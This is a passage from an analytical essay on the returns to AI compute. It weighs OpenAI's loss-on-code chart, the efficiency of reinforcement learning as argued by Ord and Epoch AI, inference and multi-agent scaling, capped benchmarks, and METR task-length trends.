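With a floor of 0.3, the reducible loss fell from 0.571 to 0.461, a ratio of 1.24. Raising that ratio to the power 6.5 gives a multiple of about 4. With a floor of 0.6, the reducible loss fell from 0.271 to 0.161, a ratio of 1.68, and the multiple is about 29. The table gives the results for other floors, for the step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and for the step that would take the unreleased model to 0.70.

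| Assumed floor | GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 | GPT-5.3 Codex to GPT-6.2 | Unreleased model to 0.70 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.7 times | 2.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 0.3 | 2.2 times | 4.0 times | 1.6 times |
| 0.5 | 3.2 times | 9.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 0.6 | 4.4 times | 29 times | 6.1 times |
| 0.7 | 8.1 times | about 800 times | out of reach |

At Forethought's rate of twelvefold a year, effective compute would have grown about sevenfold between the release of GPT-5.3 Codex in February 2026 and the chart's publication in November. The fall in 2026 therefore matches the usual trend if the floor is near 0.45, but is several times more than the trend would produce if the floor is 0.6. So the steepness of the line on the chart doesn't show whether OpenAI's effective compute grew unusually fast.

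All of these figures use an exponent that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to much smaller models and mostly to ordinary text. The corrected exponent of 0.178 lowers the 4 to about 3.3 and the 29 to about 19. Neither exponent seems to suit OpenAI's code. Suppose the 70-fold increase in compute from GPT-3 to GPT-4 was split evenly, with about an eightfold increase to GPT-3.5 and another to GPT-4. With an exponent of 0.154, the fall from 0.99 to 0.91 matches an eightfold increase only if the floor is about 0.70. The unreleased model is already at 0.732, and OpenAI expects its successors to reach 0.68, which is below that floor. A smaller exponent would fit the series better.

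The step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 can replace the borrowed exponent as the measure. If about 8 times the compute lowered the loss from 0.99 to 0.91, the fall in 2026 corresponds to roughly 30 times the effective compute with a loss floor of zero, 40 times with a floor of 0.3 and 125 times with a floor of 0.6. These multiples are well above the usual trend for nine months, so 2026 would be either a real acceleration or a year in which OpenAI released several years' gains at once. However, they depend on a guess about GPT-3.5 and on two rounded losses, and any improvement in algorithms between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 would raise them further.

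### Doubts about the measurement

All of this assumes that the chart's measurements are comparable across models. Mowshowitz reports that Toby Ord suspects the line's shape is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible, partly because OpenAI admits that its held-out text is small. A small sample of one company's code may by chance suit one training recipe better than another, and a few heavily repeated patterns could shift the average.

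A more specific worry is that OpenAI changed its tokenizer, the program that divides text into tokens. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used one called cl100k, and OpenAI switched to o200k with GPT-4o in 2024. The newer tokenizer has about twice the vocabulary, so its tokens tend to be longer, which raises the loss per token. If the average token in the test code grew by 5 percent, a loss of 0.87 with the old tokenizer would become 0.91 with the new one, which would hide an improvement of that size after GPT-4. It is unclear whether OpenAI corrected for the change. If it didn't, the switch could explain part of the flat stretch, but not the fall in 2026 unless OpenAI changed tokenizers again.

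Loss on code can be a poor guide to a model's general ability, and a larger sample of code would not fix this. OpenAI acknowledges the problem for GPT-2 and GPT-3, given what those models were trained on. It chose its internal code as the test text because its researchers rely most on the loss on that code. The problem may also affect newer models, though less severely. A developer that raises the share of code in its training data will get a lower loss on code, even if the model becomes no better at law or medicine. Testing the same models on general text would show how much of the improvement is specific to code, and Pachocki says that general text would still allow a fair comparison with the older models.

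Researchers at Google DeepMind have objected that a low perplexity score does not prove a model is accurate, according to PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits*. Base models learn to predict what people actually wrote, including their mistakes. A model that expects a common bug where programmers often make one has a lower loss than a model that expects the correct line. This counts against using loss to measure truthfulness or reliability, but counts less against using it to track the return on pretraining, which only requires measuring how much prediction improved.

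The loss also does not reflect anything that happens after pretraining. OpenAI concedes that reasoning in written steps does not reduce the loss, although it raises capability drastically. Mowshowitz says that the measure therefore misses "at least half the picture". Comparing the flat losses of 2023 to 2025 with OpenAI's whole compute budget would show almost no return, even though its products improved enormously in those years. The fair comparison for a base model's loss is with pretraining compute alone, including the experiments behind the run.

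### Microsoft's model and the missing compute figures

OpenAI's essay doesn't report the compute used for any of the runs, so the series shows progress per run, not per FLOP. A fall of 0.11 would be an excellent return if GPT-6.2 had used the same compute as GPT-5.3 Codex, but a fairly ordinary one if it had used 50 times as much.

Some indirect evidence comes from Microsoft, which reported that its base model, MAI-2 Base, has a loss of 0.819 on OpenAI's test code. Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft AI, said in a post quoted by Mowshowitz that OpenAI had permitted the test and that both companies use the same tokenizer, which makes the numbers directly comparable. He placed the model "in the same ballpark" as the base of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Mint's *Microsoft AI CEO claims its model beats OpenAI's GPT-5.6 using less compute*, citing Business Insider, reports that in October he had told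 employees Microsoft's base model was stronger than Sol's and had used a quarter of the compute.

Microsoft has also released enough detail for a rough estimate of the compute used in its own run. Exame's *Microsoft usa 16 mil chips da Nvidia para treinar sua nova aposta* (2026) says that the model, which it calls MAI-Base-2, trained on 16,000 Nvidia GB200 chips for 38 days. It has 2.8 trillion parameters, of which 80 billion are active for each token. A GB200 chip performs up to about $2.5 \times 10^{15}$ operations a second at 16-bit precision and twice as many at 8-bit. Large runs typically achieve about 20 to 40 percent of the peak, so the total lies between about $3 \times 10^{25}$ and $10^{26}$ FLOP. The lower end is more plausible, because with 80 billion active parameters the upper end would mean training on about 200 trillion tokens.

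If Suleyman's quarter is right, the base of GPT-5.6 Sol took roughly $10^{26}$ to $4 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, or 5 to 20 times Forethought's figure for GPT-4. Its loss is about 0.82, assuming that "the same ballpark" means nearly equal, compared with 0.91 for GPT-4. The loss fell by 0.07 to 0.13 for each tenfold increase in compute. From GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, again assuming that GPT-4 used eight times the compute, it fell by about 0.09 per tenfold increase. On these rough numbers, OpenAI's return per tenfold increase in compute has hardly changed since 2023, while its return per FLOP has fallen by about the same factor as compute has grown. The later figure includes three years of better algorithms, so the return on compute alone would be lower.

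The quarter is the least reliable part of this estimate. Microsoft is a large shareholder in OpenAI and sells its models, so Suleyman may well know OpenAI's real figures, but he also had a new product to promote. He also might not have meant raw compute. According to Mint, he said that the model used 12 times less computation than an unspecified DeepSeek model "on compute efficiency". DeepSeek is a Chinese developer whose models are open to inspection, and a comparison by the startup Magic implies that DeepSeek's V4 Pro took about $8 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than even the low estimate for Microsoft's run. If Suleyman had V4 Pro in mind, he must have been comparing how much compute each method needs to reach the same loss. If the quarter is the same kind of figure, it is weak evidence of how much compute OpenAI used.

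Magic's *>10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) plots loss on private code against training FLOP for models trained with one recipe. A similar chart for OpenAI's models would answer the question. The paper measures loss in bits per byte, which removes the effect of the tokenizer. Suleyman also recommends this measure for comparisons between companies. Magic reported the results itself, and it has an interest in showing that it can compete with richer developers.

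| Training compute (FLOP, approximate) | Loss on private code (bits per byte) | Removed by the last tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| $10^{21}$ | 0.246 | – |
| $10^{22}$ | 0.222 | 10% |
| $10^{23}$ | 0.202 | 9% |
| $10^{24}$ | 0.194 | 4% |

In Magic's series, a thousandfold increase in compute reduced loss on code by 21 percent. OpenAI's loss fell by 23 percent from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.2, but it was measured on different code and reflects four years of changes in method, so Magic's result can't be used to estimate how much OpenAI increased its compute. The last step in Magic's series reduced loss less than half as much as the step before. This may mean that Magic's models are nearing the lowest achievable loss on that code, or just that its largest run was less well tuned. The same step still reduced loss on Magic's held-out mathematics problems by 9 percent.

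## Reasoning models and the cost of reinforcement learning

While the loss of OpenAI's base models barely changed, its products improved mainly through RL, which trained them to reason at length before answering. RL suits tasks where a program can check whether an attempt succeeded, such as mathematics problems with known answers or code that must pass tests. The model writes many attempts at each task, the program marks them, and training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more probable. The model can learn to reason without being shown how, because attempts that break a problem into steps or catch an early mistake succeed more often than attempts that jump to an answer. They are usually longer too, so rewarding success also lengthens the reasoning.

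Most of the benefit of reasoning models seems to come from using more tokens per answer. Ord, in *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?* (2025), compared Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, with the ordinary model it was probably built on. With the same number of tokens, the reasoning model was only slightly better. But it could make good use of about 30 times as many tokens, which produced a much larger gain. Ord estimates that the RL in this first round of reasoning models cost roughly 1 percent of the cost of training. However, using 30 times as many tokens multiplies the cost of every answer by 30.

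### Why the first rounds were cheap

At first, RL improved models with little additional compute because developers had used so little on it before. The table continues the earlier example, with 100 units of pretraining compute, 1 unit of RL compute and a gain of 5 points for each tenfold increase.

| RL compute (units) | Total training compute | Increase in RL | Increase in total |
|---|---|---|---|
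| 1 | 101 | – | – |
| 10 | 110 | 10 times | 1.1 times |
| 100 | 200 | 10 times | 1.8 times |
| 1,000 | 1,100 | 10 times | 5.5 times |
| 10,000 | 10,100 | 10 times | 9.2 times |

Each tenfold increase in RL compute adds 5 points, but going from 1 unit to 10 takes only 9 more units, while going from 1,000 to 10,000 takes 9,000 more. Ord uses the first of these increases to illustrate the move from o1 to its successor o3, which had about ten times as much RL. Once RL compute equals pretraining compute, further tenfold increases are no longer small additions to total training compute. In July 2025 xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, showed a chart at the launch of Grok 4 suggesting that it had reached that point. Ord thought OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were probably not far behind.

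### Ord's reading of OpenAI's charts

Ord estimates the return on RL from two charts OpenAI published with o1. Both show accuracy on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, one against RL compute and the other against inference compute, each over a hundredfold range. Accuracy rose from about 20 to 80 percent with more inference, but only from about 33 to 66 percent with more RL. A tenfold increase in compute therefore added about 30 points through inference and 16.5 through RL, or about 9 and 5 points per doubling.

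Ord treats the RL slope as half the inference slope. If $R$ is RL compute, $I$ is inference compute and the two effects simply add, then

$$\text{score} = a + b\log_{10} R + 2b\log_{10} I$$

Multiplying RL compute $R$ by a factor $k$ adds $b\log_{10} k$ points, as does multiplying inference compute $I$ by $\sqrt{k}$. Ten times the RL compute therefore adds as many points as about 3 times the inference compute, and matching 100 times the inference compute takes 10,000 times the RL compute.

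The 10,000 figure is a round number. At 16.5 points per tenfold increase, a rise from 20 to 80 percent takes about 4,300 times the RL compute. A chart from the launch of o3 shows accuracy on another version of AIME rising from about 26 to 88 percent over four tenfold increases. At that rate, the same rise from 20 to 80 percent takes about 7,400 times the compute.

Ord also compared whole models. For the same score, o3 needed about a third as many tokens as o1, which is what the square-root rule predicts for ten times as much RL compute. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on tests of programming and graduate-level science. But Ord inferred from this result that GPT-5 used ten times as much RL compute as o3, so the second comparison can't confirm the rule. Both comparisons also include the effects of all other improvements between the models, so if anything they overstate the benefit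 of RL.

Ord then estimates how much RL compute would match the gain from a new generation of pretraining. Each step from GPT-1 to GPT-4 took about 100 times the pretraining compute. Two older studies suggest that matching such a step through inference alone takes about 1,000 times the inference compute. By the square-root rule, the same gain would require a million times the RL compute. Grok 4 trained on 200,000 chips, and Ord calculates that a run a million times larger would need a million new datacenters of the same size and five years of the world's electricity.

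This last step is much weaker than the comparison of slopes. One of the older studies concerned board games, and squaring the result magnifies any error in it. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) provides a more recent conversion. To score 70 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions, one group of models needed about 111,000 tokens, and a group with a tenth of the training compute needed 1.6 million. Ruiloba Portilla describes the gap as 1.4 orders of magnitude, but the ratio is about 14, or roughly 1.2 orders of magnitude. If that ratio holds generally, a hundredfold increase in training compute is equivalent to increasing inference compute by a factor of about 200, or RL compute by a factor of about 43,000, which is far below a million.

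### How little each attempt teaches

Ord had already offered a reason to expect poor returns, in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025). In pretraining, the model learns something from every token. Picking one token out of a vocabulary of 100,000 conveys at most about 16 bits of information, and about 3 bits once the model can predict most of the text. In RL, the model writes a whole attempt and learns only whether it passed. If attempts pass with probability $p$, the result conveys

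$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. This is 1 bit when half the attempts pass and only 0.08 when 99 percent do, so attempts at tasks that the model already does well teach it very little.

DeepSeek's reasoning model R1 used between 12,000 and 23,000 tokens on an AIME problem, depending on the version. Ord therefore estimates that RL yields less than 1 bit of information per 10,000 tokens. For programming tasks that take a person an hour or two, he guesses that an attempt takes a million tokens. He estimates that RL provides between 1,000 and 1,000,000 times less information than pretraining for the same compute.

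Ord notes that these figures are upper limits on what a model could learn. Developers can award partial marks, which convey more information than pass or fail. Some information is also more valuable, since a customer cares more about whether a program works than about the exact wording of a forum comment. Ord suspects that the shortage of information mainly limits how broadly models improve, so that RL makes them very good at the tasks developers choose and improves them less elsewhere.

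The argument also has a gap, which a commenter pointed out below *How Well Does RL Scale?*, the first version of Ord's essay. If RL always needs 10,000 times the compute to get the same information, its curve on a logarithmic axis shifts right by four factors of ten but keeps the same slope, whereas Ord's charts show a different slope. Ord agreed. The commenter had suggested that information per token might fall during training because attempts get longer, and Ord found evidence of this in DeepSeek's paper on R1. During R1's training, the average attempt grew from about 500 tokens to 9,000 over some 8,000 steps, or roughly one token per step. The compute used after $n$ steps then grows about as $n^2$, so 100 times the compute allows only 10 times the steps. If skill rises with the logarithm of the number of steps, this halves the slope.

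If the slope for RL is half that for pretraining, 10,000 times the RL compute matches 100 times the pretraining compute. Ord's figure of a million times requires a slope of one third. The commenter guessed that the figure is between 1,000 and 10,000 times, and that developers could lower it by controlling the length of attempts and by writing more and better tasks. He suggested that they had neglected tasks because RL compute was so cheap to expand at first.

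### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI, in *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026), agrees with Ord that for tasks a model can already solve, more inference is often a better use of compute than more RL. It also accepts that RL pays off largely through longer outputs. However, it considers the evidence on slopes thin, since Ord read them off a small number of points on charts whose axes had no numbers. (Ord's November 2025 paper includes a later version of the o1 charts with relative numbers, which answers part of this.)

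A more serious objection is that the slope depends on the training algorithm. Epoch AI points to an experiment in which one RL method had more than twice the slope of another, though with much less compute than o1 used. Doubling the slope would close Ord's gap, because a tenfold increase in RL compute would then improve performance as much as a tenfold increase in inference compute. OpenAI also had little reason to make RL efficient while it was a small part of training costs, so o1 and o3 may be poor guides to later models.

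Epoch AI also says that the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls roughly 5- to 10-fold a year. At that rate, a hundredfold increase in the cost of an answer would disappear in two to three years. This helps customers who are content with an existing capability more than it helps a developer trying to reach a new one, whose first customers must pay the full price.

A commenter on Ord's essay argued that RL lets models complete much longer tasks, for which buyers will pay much more. Ord doubts that most buyers will. He answered that a subscriber now pays about $1 a day and that most people would not pay more than $10, let alone the $1,000 that a thousandfold increase in inference would require. He concedes that buyers in some industries, such as software, might pay that much more.

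### Turning reasoning into training data

A developer can also turn the recurring cost of long reasoning into a one-time training cost by having a model reason at great length on many problems, keeping the solutions that pass a check, and training another model to reproduce them. The new model learns from every token of those solutions, as in pretraining, so it can learn more than one bit per attempt. According to Epoch AI, this is one way that small, cheap models catch up with earlier large ones.

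The process could also produce better frontier models. If the new model starts out better and also reasons at length, its solutions can train a still better model. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned Go in a similar way, by training its network to imitate the moves it found through long searches.

Outsiders can't easily tell how far developers have taken this. Ruiloba Portilla found that models have shrunk by about 40 percent a year relative to the best size under the 2022 scaling law, which lowers the cost of generating solutions. But developers would also shrink models just to serve customers cheaply, so Ruiloba Portilla calls the evidence circumstantial. The method also needs a reliable check, which much professional work lacks. According to Epoch AI, models trained by heavy imitation seem more brittle and do disproportionately well on benchmarks, so some of the apparent saving may not carry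 over to real work.

Ord's qualitative point holds up better than his numbers. Each additional unit of RL compute yields less, RL is no longer a trivial cost, and much of its benefit still requires longer and costlier answers. The ratio of 10,000 to 100 describes OpenAI's methods of 2024 and 2025 on one mathematics competition, and the figure of a million deserves little weight. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (October 2025), Ord expected cheap gains from only one more tenfold increase in RL. A month later he was a little less pessimistic and allowed for a hundredfold increase. He also assumed that pretraining had stalled, which the fall in OpenAI's losses in 2026 contradicts.

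His comparison is also limited to tests on which more RL and more inference both raise the score, so it leaves out tasks that a model can't solve however long it reasons. One reader of the essay argued that the main purpose of RL is to raise the level at which extra inference stops helping.

### Where more tokens help

The UK's AI Security Institute has measured that level for recent models. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models, released between May 2025 and March 2026, with much larger token budgets than usual. A model could summarize its earlier work when it ran short of context space, and could submit up to 999 answers to a task. In half of the attempts, it was told whether each answer was correct.

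The last column of the table divides the average gain by the number of tenfold increases in the budget.

| Benchmark | Usual budget (tokens) | Tested budget (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6 |
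| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1 |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

TerminalBench scores gained few points in total, but the benchmark's usual token budget was already close to the tested limit. Its scores rose almost as much per tenfold increase in budget as FrontierMath's, and all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. On HealthBench, every model stopped improving within the usual budget. Results on the other three benchmarks varied by model. Gains persisted longest on the institute's own cybersecurity exercises, which it had run on a partly different set of models. All ten models tested there were still improving at 50 million tokens.

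All five benchmarks gained far less than the 30 points per tenfold increase that Ord read off the o1 chart. This is unsurprising, because they start from budgets that already capture the easiest gains, but it means that Ord's slope for inference is no more general than his slope for RL. The FrontierMath figure is uncertain because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain differed widely between models. The scoring was also generous, since a task counted as solved if any submission was correct. Counting only the first or last lowered the results on most benchmarks.

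Newer models made better use of large token budgets. On FrontierMath, the two oldest models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5, leveled off early, while later ones mostly kept improving. McFadyen and colleagues also compared the models across the five benchmarks and a set of cybersecurity tasks. Newer models solved more tasks on all six and solved the same tasks more consistently on all but HealthBench, but they used fewer tokens per solved task on only four. Much of the progress therefore came from tasks that older models rarely or never solved, even with millions of tokens. This supports the idea that better training raises the limit on what inference can achieve, although newer models differ in pretraining as well as RL.

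Average scores can also rise when many runs gain nothing from more compute. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied ten models on 71 research and engineering tasks, some lasting 12 hours. Average scores rose from 38.3 to 44.9 between an early and a late checkpoint, but the share of models that improved on a typical task fell from 83 percent in the first interval to 48 percent in the last. A rule for stopping unpromising runs cut running time by about a third and reduced scores by only 2.4 percent on one benchmark and 3.3 percent on the other. Much of the compute in the last hours of such runs therefore added almost nothing to scores.

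### Many agents at once

A developer can run many agents in parallel instead of giving one agent more tokens. In September 2026, OpenAI announced that about 10,000 agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous open problem in mathematics, in an 88-hour run. The following month, the technology writer Ramez Naam argued that adding agents mostly speeds up work on many separate problems and does much less to raise the difficulty of the problems they can solve. In the experiments he reviewed, the gains on harder problems were log-linear at best.

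Naam also cites OpenAI's research, where token use per researcher rose 124-fold while the number of experiments each researcher ran rose 1.6-fold. If this relationship follows a power law, the exponent is about 0.1, so doubling the number of experiments would take roughly 1,000 times as many tokens. This is weak evidence about agents, because experiments also need chips and a count of experiments doesn't show how useful each one was.

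Anthropic's tests of Claude Opus 5.5 bear more directly on his claim. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next "scaling law"* reports that going from one agent to 10 improved results the most, and that adding more agents helped much less. Given two hours, 100 agents did far better than 10 or 30, but the smaller teams caught up when they had more time.

Running many agents in parallel finishes work sooner but uses more compute. Ord estimates that the speed of a team of GPT-5.6 Sol agents grows as the number of agents raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7, much as economists find for human teams. A hundred agents would then finish 10 to 25 times sooner than one agent, but use 4 to 10 times as much compute in total. A company might gladly accept that to finish AI research sooner, but the return per FLOP is lower than from a single agent.

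Naam acknowledges that he has less experimental data than he would like, and he extrapolates his curves from about 100 agents to a billion. Results from agents guided only by prompts could also understate what agents trained to work together can do. Epoch AI predicted in *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* (2025) that developers would stop relying on elaborate prompts to coordinate agents, and OpenAI has since trained some of its models to work in teams.

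However, in September 2026 researchers at Microsoft and the University of California, Berkeley, found that teams of agents beat single agents on certain benchmarks, even when the single agents had ample time and resources. On one task, only the team finished. It is unclear how far this applies beyond a few examples. The OpenAI researcher Noam Brown attributed less than 10 percent of the Navier–Stokes result to teamwork and most of the rest to the underlying model. He said that 1,000 agents might have done nearly as well as 10,000, but that OpenAI hadn't tested this because running thousands of agents is so expensive.

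## Capability gains on a capped test, a combined index and task length

The apparent return on compute also depends on how capability is measured. Ord took his slopes from scores on a mathematics competition. Scores on a single exam can't exceed 100 percent, so the gain from each tenfold increase in compute eventually shrinks. Epoch AI avoids that limit by combining many tests into one index, which has risen by about the same amount each year since 2024. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures the length of the tasks a model can complete. That length has at times grown faster than compute.

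### Tests with a maximum score

Shukla (2025) fitted a curve to accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam. The paper, *The AI Scaling Wall of Diminishing Returns*, concludes that each tenfold increase in training compute adds only 1 to 2 points. The curve reaches 90 percent at about $10^{25}$ FLOP and levels off near 95 percent. Its slope is about 12 points per tenfold increase at $10^{25}$ FLOP, 3 at $10^{26}$ and less than 1 beyond $10^{27}$. The 1 to 2 point estimate therefore applies only to runs of roughly $2.5 \times 10^{26}$ to $9 \times 10^{26}$ FLOP, well above the compute of the models used to fit the curve.

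There are only two of those models, Llama 3 70B and Claude 4.1, and Anthropic has not published the compute behind Claude. Shukla also uses an exponent of 0.34 from Hoffmann and colleagues for how loss falls with compute, but in their formula that exponent applies to the number of parameters. The exponent for compute is about 0.154, which is outside the range Shukla tried. With the smaller exponent, accuracy would probably approach its ceiling more gradually, so the estimate of 1 to 2 points deserves little weight.

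However, any such curve must eventually flatten, because a model that scores 90 percent can gain at most 10 more points. Suppose every tenfold increase in compute triples the odds of a correct answer.

| Compute (units) | Score | Points gained | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | – | 50% |
| 10 | 75% | 25 | 25% |
| 100 | 90% | 15 | 10% |
| 1,000 | 96.4% | 6.4 | 3.6% |
| 10,000 | 98.8% | 2.4 | 1.2% |

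The last step adds only 2.4 points but cuts the number of errors by two-thirds. Someone who has to find and fix every error may value that step as much as the earlier ones.

The scores in the table follow the upper half of a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) uses sigmoids for pass rates in RL because pass rates, like these scores, have a maximum. On a sigmoid, each tenfold increase in compute adds little to the score at first, then a lot, then little again. So the same method can appear to have rising or falling returns, depending on how hard the test is for the models.

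*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) provides much better evidence on MMLU-Pro, using about 7,000 models, most of them openly available. For each level of pretraining compute, the paper estimates the score that only the top 2 percent of models exceed after post-training. A sigmoid fitted these scores well. At $10^{24}$ FLOP, the estimated score was 56 percent on MMLU-Pro and 54 percent on a set of hard mathematics problems.

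Zhang and colleagues then checked whether curves fitted to older models predicted the best scores of newer ones. They did on four of the six tests, but newer models kept scoring above the curve on mathematics. Among models with 13 billion parameters, the attainable mathematics score rose from 3 to 94 percent over the period the data covers. The attainable score on MMLU-Pro rose only from 15 to 52 percent, and larger models kept a clear lead. Some of the gain in mathematics may come from more compute, since developers can train a small model on more text. But where better methods keep raising the attainable score, a curve fitted at one date underestimates the score that a given amount of compute will later produce.

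Accounting for compute also improved the predictions only moderately. The share of later models that beat the predicted limit was off by an average of 2.2 percentage points with the sigmoid and 3.6 with a flat line that ignored compute.

### CSET's forecast of 2023

*Scaling AI* (Lohn, 2023), published by CSET, was a poor guide to record scores because its projection held the method fixed. Lohn started from OpenAI's measurements of how often models of different sizes solved programming problems, and converted compute into dollars by assuming that GPT-4 cost $100 million to train. He projected that a $10 million model would solve about 64 percent of the problems, a $100 million model 74 percent and a trillion-dollar model just over 91 percent.

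When Lohn wrote, a version of GPT-4 adapted for programming already held the record at 94.4 percent, a failure rate of 5.6 percent. His projection gave a failure rate of nearly 9 percent for a model that cost 10,000 times as much to train. Lohn acknowledged this and expected the same adaptations to improve a larger model too. His curve may be a fair estimate of what scale alone can do, but it is little help in predicting what developers will achieve with a given budget.

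Lohn also thought diminishing returns were already discouraging developers from building larger models. The gap between successive GPT models had grown from about 250 days to 500 and then 1,000, and the compute used by the largest models seemed to be growing more slowly. Epoch AI's *Training compute of frontier AI models* dates the slowdown in his analysis to around 2017. Epoch AI's own estimate of roughly fivefold growth a year since 2020 suggests that developers kept rapidly increasing compute despite shrinking gains per dollar.

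### A constant gain on a combined index

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one score. Epoch AI estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together, so harder tests can still separate the best models after they score near the maximum on easier ones. It estimates that the best score has risen by about 14 to 15 points a year since 2024.

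If compute grows fivefold a year, this is 6 to 6.5 points for each doubling of compute, or 20 to 21 points for each tenfold increase. As in the earlier hypothetical example, the yearly gain stays constant while the gain per added FLOP falls fivefold a year. This calculation attributes the whole gain to compute. If algorithmic efficiency also triples every year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year, and each doubling of effective compute adds a little under 4 points. On those assumptions, if compute growth slowed to twofold a year while efficiency kept tripling, the index would still rise by 9 to 10 points a year.

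A point on the index has no fixed practical meaning, so a constant yearly gain doesn't show that models become more useful at a constant rate. Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* gives a rule of thumb for converting points into task length. Among the models METR had tested, about five points corresponded to a doubling of the length of task that a model completes 80 percent of the time. By that rule, if the index rose steadily by 14 to 15 points a year, task length would grow exponentially, multiplying by seven to eight each year.

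### Task length and compute

METR estimates time horizons from a set of software tasks, usually at a success rate of 50 percent. The horizon measures how long the tasks take humans, not how long the model runs, as Joel Becker of METR stressed in a talk covered by AI Engineer (2025). *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives horizons of about 30 seconds for GPT-3.5, 4 minutes for GPT-4, 40 minutes for o1, 3 hours for GPT-5 and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. METR's November 2026 update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), puts the horizon of recent models such as GPT-6 Astra at about a work week, according to *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026).

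The growth rates of compute and the horizon together give a return on compute. Suppose compute $C$ doubles every $T_C$ months and the horizon $H$ doubles every $T_H$ months. After $t$ months,

$$\frac{C}{C_0} = 2^{t/T_C}, \qquad \frac{H}{H_0} = 2^{t/T_H}$$

The first equation gives $t = T_C \log_2(C/C_0)$. Putting this into the second gives

$$\frac{H}{H_0} = \left(\frac{C}{C_0}\right)^{T_C/T_H}$$

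The exponent is the doubling time of compute divided by the doubling time of the horizon. At fivefold growth a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. The last column of the table instead uses effective compute, which doubles about every 3.1 months, again assuming that efficiency triples every year.

| Horizon doubles every | Exponent for compute | Horizon after ten times the compute | Exponent for effective compute |
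|---|---|---|---|
| 6.8 months | 0.76 | 5.8 times longer | 0.45 |
| 4 months | 1.3 | 20 times longer | 0.77 |
| 3.6 months | 1.44 | 28 times longer | 0.85 |

The first row is close to METR's earlier long-run estimate of seven months. METR's original chart showed a doubling every four months, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), and Faisal gives 3.6 months for the update. Each added FLOP extends task length by less than the last if the exponent is 0.76, and by more if it is 1.3. A difference of a few months in the doubling time therefore determines whether returns diminish or increase.

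But the exponent for compute also reflects every other source of progress, including better algorithms, training data and software around the model. The exponents in the last column are all below 1. Bengio and colleagues cite estimates that efficiency improves twofold to sixfold a year, which give exponents between about 0.6 and 0.9 when the horizon doubles every four months. Task length would then grow nearly in proportion to effective compute, or somewhat more slowly, and the apparent increasing returns would come from the algorithms.

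METR examined Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks and found that its capability index had been rising 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR was confident that faster growth in compute was not the cause and very tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. If a task horizon starts doubling twice as often while compute grows as before, the exponent relating the horizon to compute doubles, even if each FLOP yields no more capability than it did with the old methods.

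The attribution is hard to check because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful. Naam also cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration.

Some of the recent speed may also come from early rounds of RL, which used little compute. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from threefold before 2024. It predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once RL took up a sizable share of compute. METR's November figure, a doubling every 3.6 months, is still about tenfold a year, so it shows no slowdown yet.

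### How small errors limit long tasks

A small gain in accuracy can greatly increase the length of task a model completes, because a long task gives it many chances to fail. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, worked out the effect for a model that gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the other steps, and never corrects a mistake. Its chance of completing $t$ steps is $p^t$. The number of steps it completes with probability $s$ is therefore

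$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

At 99 percent accuracy per step, a model has even odds of finishing a task of about 69 steps. At 99.5 percent, that length rises to about 138 steps, so a gain of half a percentage point on a capped scale doubles it. When accuracy is high, this length, called the 50 percent horizon, is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate per step, so halving the error rate doubles the horizon.

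This explains how task length can keep growing while test scores flatten, but it doesn't make returns on compute increase. If the error rate falls as some power of compute, the horizon rises as the same power. With an exponent of 0.76, ten times the compute would have to cut the error rate to about a sixth of its previous value. With an exponent of 1.3, it would have to cut it to about a twentieth. In the 2022 scaling law, ten times the compute removes only about a third of the reducible loss. Loss differs from errors per step, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that larger pretraining runs explain only part of the growth in task length. RL and longer reasoning probably explain much of the rest.

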